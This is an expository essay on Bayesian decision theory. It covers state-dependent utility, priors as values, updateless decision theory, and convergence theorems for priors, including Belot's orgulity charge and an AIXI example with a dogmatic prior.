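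Baccelli illustrates this with Mr. Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. The example goes back to *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. Suppose Mr. Smith thinks the two results equally likely, but would be more cautious about money if his wife died. The utility of x dollars is x if she lives and √x if she dies. One ticket pays if she lives and a spinner stops on a particular one of its five equal sectors. He gives a credence of 0.1 to both happening. Another ticket pays if she dies. For a prize of $100, the tickets have expected utilities of 10 and 5, so he prefers the bet on her survival. For a prize of $9, they have expected utilities of 0.9 and 1.5, so he prefers the bet on her death. This reversal violates Savage's axioms, so his choices at least reveal that there is a problem.

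Suppose that every sum would be worth half as much to him after her death. His choices then satisfy all the axioms. He is willing to lose up to $2 if she dies in order to gain $1 if she lives, so Savage's method gives him a credence of 2/3 in her survival, though his actual credence is 1/2. If his wife used that number to decide whether to have the operation, she would be relying partly on how much he values money with and without her.

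A defender of Savage could describe the outcomes more fully, treating "$100 as a widower" and "$100 with my wife alive" as different outcomes, which nobody expects to have the same utility. But Savage's theorem requires preferences between all possible acts, including one that gives Mr. Smith $100 with his wife alive in the state in which she dies. No one could offer him that act, so the fuller description saves the assumption by requiring preferences about options he could never be given.

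Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made a related criticism with an example about currencies, which Baccelli adapts. Suppose a dollar will buy one euro if some event happens and half a euro if it doesn't, and someone is indifferent between winning a dollar if the event happens and winning a dollar if it doesn't. The axioms don't determine which currency we should assume is worth the same to them in both cases. If we assume it is the dollar, their credence in the event is 1/2. If we assume it is the euro, they are treating one euro if the event happens as equal to half a euro if it doesn't, so their credence is 1/3.

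Choices reveal more when people can influence which state comes about. In Karni's theory, a person chooses a plan for what to do and how to bet after each possible observation. A man might plan to start exercising and buy health insurance if a blood test shows high cholesterol. Suppose his credences in staying healthy and in having a heart attack are 0.8 and 0.2 if he does nothing, and 0.9 and 0.1 if he exercises. To represent him as having even credences if he does nothing, we would have to divide his credence in staying healthy by 1.6 and his credence in having a heart attack by 0.4. The same division turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.5625 and 0.25, which don't sum to 1 and so can't be his credences if he exercises.

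Baccelli proves more generally that the rival priors disappear if there are as many sets of probabilities as states and none of these sets is a weighted sum of the others. He also shows that influence isn't necessary. Some people judge each act by the least favourable of several priors, and since that prior may differ from act to act, their choices can provide the variety of probabilities that the proof requires. In both cases, however, he has to assume that if utilities depend on the state, they do so in the same way for every act. This is weaker than Savage's assumption, but choices can't confirm it either.

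### Probability and "shouldness"

Savage attached credences to states and utilities to outcomes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey attached both to the same propositions, in a theory for which Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a refreshing swim with friends. How good the swim would be depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, and how bad a cramp would be depends on how likely the swimmer is to drown. In Bolker's version, the value of every outcome depends in this way on the probabilities of more specific outcomes, so no outcome has a utility independent of beliefs.

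The utility of a proposition A is the average utility of the worlds in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about decision theory, gave this average a simple form. Take a finite number of worlds, and scale their utilities so that all are positive and the overall average is 1. For each world, let q be its probability p times its utility u. Then

EU(A) = Q(A) / P(A)

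where P(A) and Q(A) are the sums of p and q over the worlds in which A is true. The q's are positive and sum to 1, so they look just like probabilities. Nesov called Q "shouldness". The idea of representing preferences by a ratio of two measures is older, and Samet and Schmeidler (2019) trace it to Bolker's axioms.

Nesov pointed out that we can mix the two measures without changing any preference. The new ones are

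p′ = αp + (1 − β)q and q′ = βq + (1 − α)p

The table shows the effect on three worlds when α and β are both 0.8.

| World | p | q | Utility, q/p | p′ | q′ | New utility, q′/p′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| b | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| c | 0.25 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 1.66 |

World c has become more probable and world a less probable, but the order of preference is the same, even for combinations such as "a or b".

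Nesov printed the condition for preserving the order as α > β, which must be a slip. The values in the table preserve the order without meeting that condition. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, which do meet it, the new utilities are about 0.79 for a and 0.56 for c, so the order is reversed. If r is the old ratio q/p, the new one is (βr + 1 − α) / (α + (1 − β)r). As long as p′ stays positive, the new ratio rises with r exactly when αβ > (1 − α)(1 − β), which simplifies to α + β > 1.

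Mixing allows much less freedom than rescaling did in Savage's theory. It multiplies each world's probability by α + (1 − β)u, which depends only on how good the world is, so equally good worlds keep their relative probabilities. Broome describes a test that uses this. Suppose A and B are equally good and C is worse than both. If "A or C" is better than "B or C", A must be more probable than B, because C is less likely to be the true one in "A or C" than in "B or C". If there were no limit to how good or bad worlds could be, only a constant multiplier of this kind would stay positive, so preferences would fix all the probabilities.

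We can't choose a prior and then obtain any preferences we like by adjusting the utilities. Suppose worlds a, b and c are equally probable, and someone prefers a to b and b to c. That person must also prefer "a or c" to "b or c", since the expected utility of each is a simple average and a is better than b. With a different prior, someone who ranks the three worlds the same way can coherently prefer "b or c". If the probabilities of a, b and c are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 and their utilities are 10, 8 and 1, "a or c" has an expected utility of 3.25 and "b or c" one of about 5.7, because the probability of c is 3/4 given "a or c" but only 1/3 given "b or c".

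Nesov concluded that choosing a prior is part of working out what one prefers. Since human values are complicated, he didn't expect a simple answer to either problem. His conclusion goes beyond the algebra, which shows that two measures can exchange some of their weight without affecting preferences, but not that a prior is itself a preference. The algebra also starts from preferences that a person's choices may never reveal. If no action would make "a or c" true, nobody has to choose it over "b or c". Broome defends Jeffrey's theory as an account of how good things are, but allows that it may fail as an account of how to decide.

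### The prior as a measure of caring

The computer engineer Wei Dai went further in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) and suggested that the prior might be one of an agent's values. He considered four readings of a prior over possible worlds. It might express beliefs about which world is the only real one, or about which of many real worlds the agent is in. It might measure how real each world is. On the fourth reading, which he leaned towards, all possible worlds are real and the prior measures how much the agent cares about each. Giving heads a credence of 0.5 then means caring equally about the worlds where the coin lands heads and those where it lands tails.

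Dai's reason was that an initial prior should represent total ignorance, yet every particular prior seems to contain information. For example, a prior that favours worlds a short program can generate depends on which universal machine runs the programs, and Dai asked where that information could have come from. All four readings face this problem, but he thought it might be less serious for the caring measure, because he is "allowed" to have arbitrary values.

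If Dai is right, priors are as open to choice as goals because they are a kind of goal. But relabelling the prior doesn't make it less arbitrary, and he admitted that it might only add another hard problem to those already grouped under "values". When a reader asked whether some choice of preferences could produce any behaviour at all, whatever probabilities mean, he answered that preferences are not completely arbitrary, since moral philosophy has arguments about what they should be. That seems right, but it weakens his case, because if people can argue about what to value, they can also argue about how much to care about each world, and someone whose weights are arbitrary may again have to explain them.

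Another reader objected that the view makes wishful thinking reasonable, because if no fact settles which world is real, people could adopt a prior on which everything turns out well. Dai replied that the reader didn't in fact care only about such worlds. He added that people also don't give everything infinite utility, even though doing so would make every outcome look wonderful. He then asked what the reader would do after hearing a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. Someone who still wouldn't spend all their money on lottery tickets must already care more about simple worlds, where wishing doesn't affect the draw.

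Dai's reply is a good answer to anyone considering a switch to a wishful prior, because the switch looks bad by their current weights. It doesn't help with a person who has always cared mostly about the worlds in which their ticket wins. We would ordinarily say that this person is wrong about their chances, but on Dai's view we can only say that they have unusual values. His reply therefore explains why few people think wishfully, but doesn't show that those who do are making a mistake. The reader also resisted because he had tried wishing for things when he was younger and it hadn't worked.

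### Choosing a policy in advance

If the prior is a set of values, we need to explain what evidence, such as the reader's memory of failed wishes, does. Dai answers with updateless decision theory, in which an agent uses its prior to choose a policy that specifies what to do after each possible observation. The agent never revises the prior, which serves as a fixed set of weights.

In most situations this leads to the same choices as updating. Suppose Ann decides, before drawing from the urn, how she will bet if the ball is white. The mostly white urn counts for 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 in this decision, and the mostly black one for 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. These weights are in the same ratio as her posteriors, 3 to 1, so she makes the same bet as if she had updated. When she sees the ball, she learns which part of the policy to carry out, but she still cares about the two urns as much as before.

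The methods diverge when what an agent would do after one observation affects what happens after another. In a standard example called counterfactual mugging, someone who is very good at predicting people tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks Ann for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid after tails. Suppose it lands tails. If Ann updates on this, she disregards what would have happened after heads and keeps her money. If she follows the policy that looked best in advance, she pays, because a policy of paying earns her about 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average.

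One of Dai's readers asked what it would mean for someone to be almost certain that a coin had landed tails while still caring about the worlds where it landed heads. The reader guessed that a probability reflects both how much one can influence a world and how much one cares about it, and Dai pointed to an earlier post of his on decision theory for the details. The guess makes sense of Ann's position, but it brings back some of what the caring measure was meant to replace, because how much a payment can affect a world seems to be a question of fact that Ann could get wrong.

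The mathematician David Matolcsi (2026) develops a similar view in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*. He gives only about 0.1% of his caring to worlds weighted by their mathematical simplicity, and the rest to worlds weighted by other qualities, such as drama or beauty. Yet he acts mostly as if he lived in a simple world. If this were one of the most dramatic worlds, he would expect to see dragons, and there would be no reason for every object to fall with the same acceleration. It is also hard to see how his actions here could help such worlds. By his rough, admittedly made-up numbers, simple worlds account for about 80% of his influence once he has seen how orderly his surroundings are. The figure rises to about 99% when he allows for living at an important time and having little idea how to help the other worlds.

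### Bets that depend on values

Matolcsi's view grew out of an attempt to define probabilities by betting odds. *Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi, 2026) starts from the odds at which a person would take either side of a bet. Betting with money raises Mr. Smith's problem again. A person may think hyperinflation quite likely and still prefer a dollar if it doesn't happen to ten dollars if it does, because ten dollars would then buy almost nothing.

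Matolcsi then tries bets on experiences in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. Each time she wakes, she chooses between getting a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one with probability p. Her credence in heads is supposed to be the value of p at which she has no preference between the two.

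If two forgotten chocolates are exactly twice as good as one, the bet on heads is worth 1/2 and the alternative is worth p/2 + p. These are equal when p is 1/3. But she might think that having the same experience twice is no better than having it once. The alternative then gives her at least one chocolate with probability p after heads and 1 − (1 − p)² after tails. Setting the average of these equal to 1/2 gives a p of about 0.382. Two people could therefore agree about the coin, the drug and the number of wakings, and still have different "probabilities" because they value repeated experiences differently.

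The best prize Matolcsi finds is a happy planet that appears far away, where nothing on Earth can affect its value. This brings the answer back to 1/3 and works well for questions about rain or inflation. It fails when the question is whether we live in a simulation, because it isn't clear whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it. For such questions, he gives up on probabilities and asks only what to do.

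One could conclude instead that betting odds are a poor measure of belief. Matolcsi expects this reply and denies that belief involves anything more than betting. He says that anticipating something means betting one's time on thinking about its consequences. But betting time has the same problem as betting money, because people also spend time on unlikely things when the stakes are high. Parents may think for hours about what they would do in a house fire and never about what they would do if it drizzled, although they are far more confident that it will drizzle.

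Others would rather not choose between a caring measure and an objective prior. Schmied (2026), in *PSA*, suggests adding up all the cases in which an agent's next observation could occur, using a number system in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. Schmied acknowledges that the main difficulty is that the result depends on the order in which we add the cases. If there are infinitely many rainy worlds and infinitely many dry ones, listing them alternately makes the proportion of rainy worlds one half, but listing two rainy worlds for each dry one makes it two thirds. Schmied thinks a universal machine might supply the only principled order. The choice of machine would then be as arbitrary as it was for Dai.

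### Unlikely and unimportant

In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) accepts that we can rescale probabilities and utilities together without changing any decision. He denies that we are therefore free to do so, because calling an event unlikely means something different from saying that what happens in it matters less. He needs this distinction because he later argues, from beliefs about where priors come from, that rational agents should usually share a prior.

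He is surely right about the meanings of the words. If a friend asked the man and the woman in the weather example how likely rain was, they would give different answers. But the friend would learn this only from their answers, because they make the same choices between concerts and films. So without Savage's assumption or a similar one, Hanson's distinction does need evidence beyond choices. The philosopher David Lewis thought that interpreting people also means asking what it would be reasonable for them to believe and want, but that standard is an addition to what their choices reveal.

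Besides speech, we could use people's preferences between imaginary lotteries, as Karni (2003) does in *On the Representation of Beliefs by Probabilities*. We could ask Mr. Smith to suppose that his wife's chances were even, and to say how much money if she died would be worth as much to him as a dollar if she survived. If he says two dollars, money is worth half as much to him if she dies. Since he bets on her survival as if his odds were 2 to 1, his real odds must be even. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to extend preferences beyond choices in some such way. Economists who distrust what people say about imaginary cases will be reluctant to accept this, but Mr. Smith can have a belief that no bet would reveal.

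The two people in the weather example also differ in accuracy, which doesn't depend on their choices or on what they mean. Suppose it rains on 20% of days like this one. Her credence of 0.2 in rain then has an average squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for his credence of 0.5. He is less accurate, even though both choose equally well by their own standards. The weather records don't show that he is wrong to care more about dry days. Such records also can't test a prior over whole possible worlds, the kind of prior Dai wanted to count as a value, because nobody observes more than one world.

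## When evidence overrides the prior and when it does not

Suppose Ann and Ben want to know the chance that a bent coin lands heads. Ann spreads her credence evenly over every chance from 0 to 1, as Laplace did, while Ben expects the chance to be near 0.1. Statisticians often write such priors as Beta(*a*, *b*), which works roughly as if the person had already seen *a* heads and *b* tails. Ann's prior is Beta(1, 1) and Ben's is Beta(10, 90). After *h* heads in *n* tosses, each person's credence that the next toss will land heads is (*a* + *h*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

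| Tosses | Heads | Ann's estimate | Ben's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.598 | 0.350 | 0.248 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.600 | 0.595 | 0.005 |

Ben's estimate is a weighted average of the 0.1 he started with and the 0.6 he observes. His prior counts as 100 imaginary tosses, so after 100 real tosses his estimate is halfway between the two. After 10,000 real tosses, the imaginary ones make up only about 1% of the total.

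The difference between the two priors is still there, however, and it is easiest to see with only two hypotheses. If we write out Bayes' rule for each hypothesis and divide one by the other, P(E) cancels:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

Evidence multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio. Suppose another coin either has two heads or is fair. Ann's odds on two heads are 1 to 1, and Ben's are 1 to 1,000. A two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to land heads, so each toss that lands heads doubles both Ann's and Ben's odds.

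| Heads in a row | Ann's odds | Ben's odds | Ann's credence | Ben's credence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 32 to 1,000 | 0.970 | 0.031 | 0.939 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 1,024 to 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.506 | 0.493 |
| 20 | about a million to 1 | about 1,000 to 1 | 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Ann's odds are a thousand times Ben's in every row, and no evidence they share can change that ratio as long as they agree about the likelihoods. The first five heads almost double the gap between their credences. By the end, their credences are close only because both are close to 1.

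The remaining difference can affect what they do. Suppose a bet pays $1 if the coin has two heads and costs $10,000 if it is fair. After twenty heads, Ann expects to gain 99 cents and Ben expects to lose about $9.

The same is true of the bent coin. Ann began with equal credence in chances very close to 0.6 and chances very close to 0.1, while Ben gave the second group about 2 × 10²⁴ times as much credence as the first. After 10,000 tosses, their odds between the two groups still differ by that factor. But the 6,000 heads in those tosses favour 0.6 over 0.1 by a factor more than 3,000 digits long, so the difference no longer shows in their estimates.

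Evidence can override a prior only when the hypotheses predict different things. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, imagines someone who hears the results of a series of coin tosses and has to work out both which way the coin is biased and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. If Ann is 90% confident that it is a quarter and Ben is 10% confident, they will disagree just as much after a million tosses, provided neither thinks the type of coin is related to its bias.

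### What the convergence theorems establish

In 1948, the mathematician Joseph Doob proved a very general theorem about learning. As presented in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986), it concerns a person who believes that the observations are independent draws from a single distribution, and who has a prior over what that distribution might be. If the candidate distributions all make different predictions, this person should be certain that their posterior would concentrate ever more tightly around the true one if the observations went on forever.

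Under Doob's theorem, a person is certain by their own prior that they will converge to the truth. They can still fail to converge if the truth is among a set of candidates to which their prior gives a total credence of zero. Belot's example is someone who starts out certain that a coin has a one-third chance of landing heads. They will converge to the truth only if the chance really is one third, yet they satisfy the theorem because they give no credence to any other chance.

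If the hypotheses can be put in a list and each has some credence, there are no exceptions, because a hypothesis with positive credence can't belong to a set whose total credence is zero. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) states the result for this case. If the data are independent draws from the true distribution and the prior gives that distribution any credence, the posterior probability of that distribution approaches 1 with probability 1.

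The relative entropy between the true hypothesis and a rival measures how fast evidence overrides the prior. It is the amount by which each observation raises, on average, the natural logarithm of the odds on the truth against the rival. If a coin's true chance of heads is 0.6, this amount is about 0.020 per toss against the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Someone who starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the fair coin should reach even odds after about 343 tosses, and someone who starts at a million to one should need twice as many. If the rival hypothesis is a 0.59 chance of heads, overcoming odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about 33,000 tosses. So the similarity of the hypotheses can matter more than an extreme prior.

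Doob's theorem compares one person's opinions with the truth. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins compared two people's opinions with each other, without assuming that the observations are independent or that either person is right. According to QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*, the crucial condition is about which events get zero credence. Suppose Ben gives some credence to every event to which Ann does. Then Ann should be certain that, as they both watch the same data, the largest difference between their credences in any event about the future will shrink to zero. If Ann also gives some credence to every event to which Ben does, he should be certain of this too.

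To see why, take Ann's credence in the whole series of results so far and divide it by Ben's. Under the condition, she is certain that this ratio will settle at some positive number. Each new result multiplies the ratio by her credence in that result divided by his. If the ratio settles, these factors must approach 1, which means that their predictions are getting closer.

The condition can hold in only one direction. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin is exactly fair, while Ben has a credence of one half that it is fair and spreads the other half evenly over all the possible chances of heads. Ann is certain that Ben will come to agree with her. Ben can't be certain that they will agree, because he thinks there is an even chance that the coin is biased, in which case Ann would still be certain that it is fair.

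If Ben spread all his credence evenly, the condition would fail in both directions. He would give a credence of 0, and she a credence of 1, to the long-run frequency of heads being exactly one half, and neither credence would ever change. Their predictions about the next toss would still converge if the coin were fair.

Two arbitrary priors may not overlap in the way the theorem requires. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* argues that, mathematically, failure to merge is the general rule, and that a theory of learning therefore needs substantive restrictions on beliefs.

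### Hypotheses with no credence

A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a likelihood. Someone who gives the true hypothesis a prior of zero may therefore become confident in a false one. Suppose a coin is fair, but someone considers only two possible chances of heads, 0.2 and 0.7. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true hypothesis is missing, the posterior concentrates on whichever hypotheses are closest to it in relative entropy. Here the closest is 0.7, so the person will become practically certain that the coin favours heads, even though it lands heads half the time.

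Counterinduction can survive in the same way. Someone who inverts Laplace's rule is certain that the two colours will balance out in the long run, whereas a follower of Laplace gives an exact balance a credence of zero. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem therefore does not apply to them, and no run of reds, however long, will make their credences converge.

Even a very small credence in Laplace's rule would change this. Before any draws, the follower of Laplace gives ten reds in a row a credence of 1 in 11, while the counterinductivist gives the same run about 1 in 40 million. Suppose the counterinductivist also has a credence of one in a million that Laplace's rule is the right one for this urn. Ten reds would then multiply the odds on Laplace's rule by about 3.6 million, to about 3.6 to 1 in its favour, and the credence that the next ball is red would be about 0.74. But coherence doesn't require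 anyone to give Laplace's rule even a one-in-a-million credence to begin with.

We can't solve this by forbidding priors from assigning zero credence because, as Lin objected, that would rule out an even spread over a coin's possible biases. Belot points out a more general difficulty. In any reasonable space with uncountably many hypotheses, every prior gives zero credence to some topologically large set. A set is large in this sense if everything outside it forms a "meagre" set. A meagre set is a union of countably many sets, each of which has gaps everywhere.

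A weaker requirement is enough for coins. The prior must have "full support", which means it gives some credence to every range of chances, however narrow. Diaconis and Freedman report that with finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin or an ordinary die, a person whose prior has full support will converge to the truth, whatever it is. Ann's and Ben's Beta priors both have full support.

### A die with infinitely many faces

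When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, full support doesn't guarantee that the posterior will converge on the truth. Diaconis and Freedman give the example of a die that can land on any positive whole number, with an unknown probability for each. In 1963 Freedman constructed a prior with full support that fails in this setting. The true distribution is that of the number of coin tosses needed to get a first head when the chance of heads is 1/4, but the posterior converges on the distribution for a chance of 3/4. The person therefore becomes certain that the average is one and a third tosses, even though the data average four.

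This can happen because full support counts a distribution as close to the truth if it gives nearly the right probabilities to the first few numbers, even if it is badly wrong about the others. Suppose a distribution gives nearly the right probabilities to the numbers up to ten, but a total probability of only 10⁻³⁰ to all larger numbers. About 6% of the true results are larger than ten, and each of these is strong evidence against it. On average (taking logarithms), each observation favours the truth by about 39 to 1 over this distribution, but by only 9 to 1 over the wrong answer of 3/4. If all the credence near the truth belongs to distributions like this, the evidence will shift credence towards the wrong answer.

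In the topological sense, most pairs of a prior and a true distribution lead to such a failure, in which the posterior does not converge to the truth. But with some priors, the posterior converges whatever the truth is. One such prior comes from breaking a stick at random. The first piece is the probability of a 1, a random fraction of what remains is the probability of a 2, and so on. Freedman showed that people can keep whatever opinions they have about a finite number of outcomes and use stick-breaking for the rest. Learning is therefore still possible, but the general failure is a reason to choose priors carefully.

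Diaconis and Freedman write that Bayesians tended to respond that "nobody would ever use a prior like that". They answered with a kind of prior that a statistician had proposed for practical use. It is used to estimate an unknown quantity from repeated measurements whose errors have a symmetric distribution of otherwise unknown shape. For some distributions with three humps, the estimate never converges to the true value, although the ordinary average of the measurements would. In a large sample, the estimate is about equally likely to be near a certain value above the truth or near one equally far below it. If the distribution has a single well-behaved hump, the estimate from the same prior does converge to the true value.

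### Disagreement about what the evidence means

Ann and Ben have so far agreed about the likelihoods. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) studies what happens when people are slightly unsure of the likelihoods.

Suppose the truth is either A or B, and a test keeps reporting one or the other. Ann has a credence of 1/3 in A and Ben has one of 2/3. Ann is 99% sure that the test is right about 70% of the time, give or take half a percentage point, and spreads the other 1% evenly over every possible rate. Ben has the same opinion, except that his figure is 72%. (The numbers here are only illustrative.)

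Suppose that, in the long run, 70% of the reports are for A. Ann expected this frequency if A is true. If B were true, the test would have to be wrong 70% of the time, which she thought very unlikely. For her, the evidence favours A by about 9,900 to 1, and her credence in A rises above 0.999. Ben didn't expect a frequency of 70% under either hypothesis, and he thought it no more likely under A than under B, so he concludes that the test is uninformative and stays at 2/3. If the frequency had been 72%, Ben would have become nearly certain of A and Ann would have stayed at 1/3. Before seeing any reports, each is about 99% sure of learning the truth and almost as sure that the other won't.

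Blackwell and Dubins's theorem still holds here. Ann and Ben both come to expect that 70% of future reports will be for A. But they disagree about whether this supports A or B, and as with the nickel and the quarter, more reports can't settle it, because "A is true and 70% of reports are for A" and "B is true and 70% of reports are for A" predict the same reports.

Acemoglu and colleagues give an example in which everyone would doubt a test in this way. Radioactive residue at a few sites in a country is evidence of a secret nuclear weapons programme, but if inspectors found residue at every site they tested, they would start to suspect their instruments.

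"Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning" proves that, however well two people know the likelihoods, some tiny doubt about them would leave both people nearly certain that their opinions will end up far apart, though not every tiny doubt would. In one standard family of cases, agreement survives if people's credence in unexpected frequencies falls off as fast as a normal curve, but not if it falls off as slowly as a power law. Even where agreement eventually fails, the two people may hold very similar opinions for a long time first. This may be the most relevant point for people with limited data, who may never reach the stage at which the disagreement reappears.

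### Evidence that nobody gathers

A coin-tosser sees the results whatever they believe, but people often have to act to get evidence, and their prior may give them a reason not to. Leike and Hutter (2015) give an extreme example in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that has some credence in every computable environment and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

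Suppose the agent has two levers. Its prior favours an environment in which pulling the left lever gives the usual rewards, but pulling the right lever even once means a reward of zero for ever. The prior makes this environment 100 times as likely as the agent's ordinary mixture of environments. As long as the agent pulls the left lever, the environment and the mixture predict the same observations, so the odds stay at 100 to 1. By the agent's own calculation, pulling the right lever is worth at most 1/101, or just under 0.01. If it expects more than 0.01 from the left lever, it will keep pulling that one, even if the right lever would give a reward of 1 every time.

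Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, and they prove that one exists for every rule of behaviour that a computer could follow. The zero probabilities discussed earlier don't cause the problem, because the agent gives the truth some credence. Leike and Hutter note that an extra tendency to explore would help. But exploring looks like a bad choice to this agent, so the tendency would have to come from something other than maximizing expected reward. People can be in a similar position. Acemoglu and colleagues observe that players in repeated games may keep superstitions about moves that nobody ever makes.

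### Certainty about one's own success

Belot thinks the convergence theorems are an embarrassment to Bayesians, because they imply that Bayesians must be certain of succeeding at tasks they could easily fail. He calls this certainty "orgulity", an old word for pride.

His main example is someone who sees an endless string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to say whether it is periodic, repeating the same block for ever. Suppose they have some credence in every periodic string and some credence that the digits come from tossing a fair coin. We could show them 010101 and so on until they thought the string was probably periodic, then add irregular digits until they changed their mind. Next we could treat everything so far as a single block and repeat it until they changed their mind again. We could continue like this for ever, so they would never settle on an answer.

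According to Belot, any method that always remains open to both answers will fail on some strings in this way, whether or not it is Bayesian. But only Bayesians must assign zero credence to the whole set of strings on which they would fail, even though those strings are typical by the topological standard. A person might reasonably adopt a method while admitting that it could fail, and Belot objects that coherence forbids Bayesians to do this.

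Belot denies that the troublesome strings can be dismissed as sceptical fantasies, like the possibility that all our experiences are a dream, because the digits would eventually rule out every false hypothesis about which string they belong to. He also does not think rationality could require people to let some finite run of digits settle the question for good. A chaotic system, for example, could imitate a periodic one for a very long time.

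In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) replies that the argument fails against Bayesians who reject countable additivity. This rule says that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the credence that one of them is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. Savage's axioms don't require it. Suppose someone has a credence of one half that all ravens are black and one half that a raven of another colour will eventually turn up, but a credence of zero that it will be the first raven they see, the second, or any other in particular. Each black raven then eliminates a possibility that already had zero credence, so their credence that all ravens are black stays at one half. They can foresee that if all ravens are black, they will never learn the truth. With countable additivity, the total credence in the remaining possibilities would shrink towards zero as they saw more black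 ravens, and their confidence that all ravens are black would approach certainty.

Elga's reply shows that coherence in the weaker sense permits humility. But this weaker coherence doesn't guarantee that evidence will overcome the prior, as the example of the person watching ravens shows. Gong and colleagues argue in *Deceptive Credences* that the problem is worse, because the supposedly modest credences of Elga and others can converge to certainty in something false.

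Other critics question Belot's standard for what is typical, which has little to do with what is likely. By that standard, a typical endless series of heads and tails has no long-run frequency of heads, although a fair coin produces such a series with probability zero. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues argue that Belot's conditions are self-defeating because they require extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. They propose that people are modest if new facts can resolve their disputes with others, and use Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to explain when this is possible.

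This seems a better account of modesty, and it weakens the charge of pride. Many Bayesians already accept that the theorems describe what people should expect given their own priors, and this account doesn't change that. A counterinductivist can use the same mathematics to be certain of success.

### Finite data

In any case, nobody has unlimited evidence. For any finite set of data, and any prediction the data don't contradict, some coherent prior leads to that prediction. Such a prior can be built from two complete histories of the world. The data occur in both, but the prediction comes true only in the first. (If the prediction comes true in every history in which the data occur, the data already guarantee it.) The first history gets a credence of r and the second 1 − r, where r is any number from 0 to 1. These credences are coherent because they aren't negative and they sum to 1. The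 data rule out neither history, so the credence in the prediction after seeing the data is still r.

After seeing 10,000 red balls drawn in a row, someone could coherently be 99% confident that the next will be black if they started with a credence of 0.99 that the first 10,000 balls would be red and the next black, and 0.01 that every ball would be red.

This prior is very narrow, since it gives no credence to anything else, but we can mix it with a more open-minded one, such as Laplace's. If the open-minded prior starts with a share of 1%, its share after the data will be at most 1%, because the narrow prior predicted the data perfectly. The final credence will therefore be within 0.01 of r. Requiring exchangeability, so that only the number of balls of each colour matters, wouldn't solve the problem either. For any number of tosses n, someone could start with the prior Beta(10n, 90n).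 If 60% of the tosses land heads, their estimate of the chance of heads will rise only from 0.1 to about 0.105.

Enough data would overwhelm any of these mixed and Beta priors. But for any amount of data, there is another prior that it would not overwhelm, and adding more data only changes which priors those are. No real person has a prior tailored to a particular run of 10,000 balls. That is a fact about people, and perhaps about what is reasonable, but the probability axioms don't rule out such a prior.

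The claim that evidence washes out priors can therefore be true of particular people. Suppose two people agree about what each hypothesis predicts, the hypotheses predict different things, and both people see the relevant evidence. Suppose both also give some credence to the truth or, in a simple case like the coin, to every narrow range around it. Enough evidence will then very probably bring their credences as close together as we like, even if their odds still differ by a factor of a thousand. The claim is false if it means that the evidence anyone has so far would bring every coherent person to roughly the same opinion. Any such convergence also depends on likelihoods, which terminal goals do not have.

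## Whether anything does for goals what evidence does for priors

A person who has learned some evidence E can calculate the expected utility of an act *a* by going through every possible world *w* and adding up the results:

EU(*a* | E) = Σ P(*w* | *a*, E) × u(*w*)

P(*w* | *a*, E) is the person's credence that *w* is the actual world, given the act and the evidence, and u(*w*) is the utility of that world. E appears only in the first factor, so evidence can change an act's value by changing what the person expects from it, but it doesn't change the value of each world.

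Suppose a patient gives recovery a utility of 100 and continued illness a utility of 0, and subtracts 10 for the nausea a drug causes. She thinks she has a 60% chance of recovering with the drug and a 30% chance without it. Taking the drug has an expected utility of 60 − 10 = 50, compared with 30 without it, so she wants to take it. Then a trial finds that patients on the drug recover no more often than patients who don't take it. The drug's expected utility falls to 30 − 10 = 20, and she no longer wants it. She still wants to recover just as much, which is why the result matters to her.

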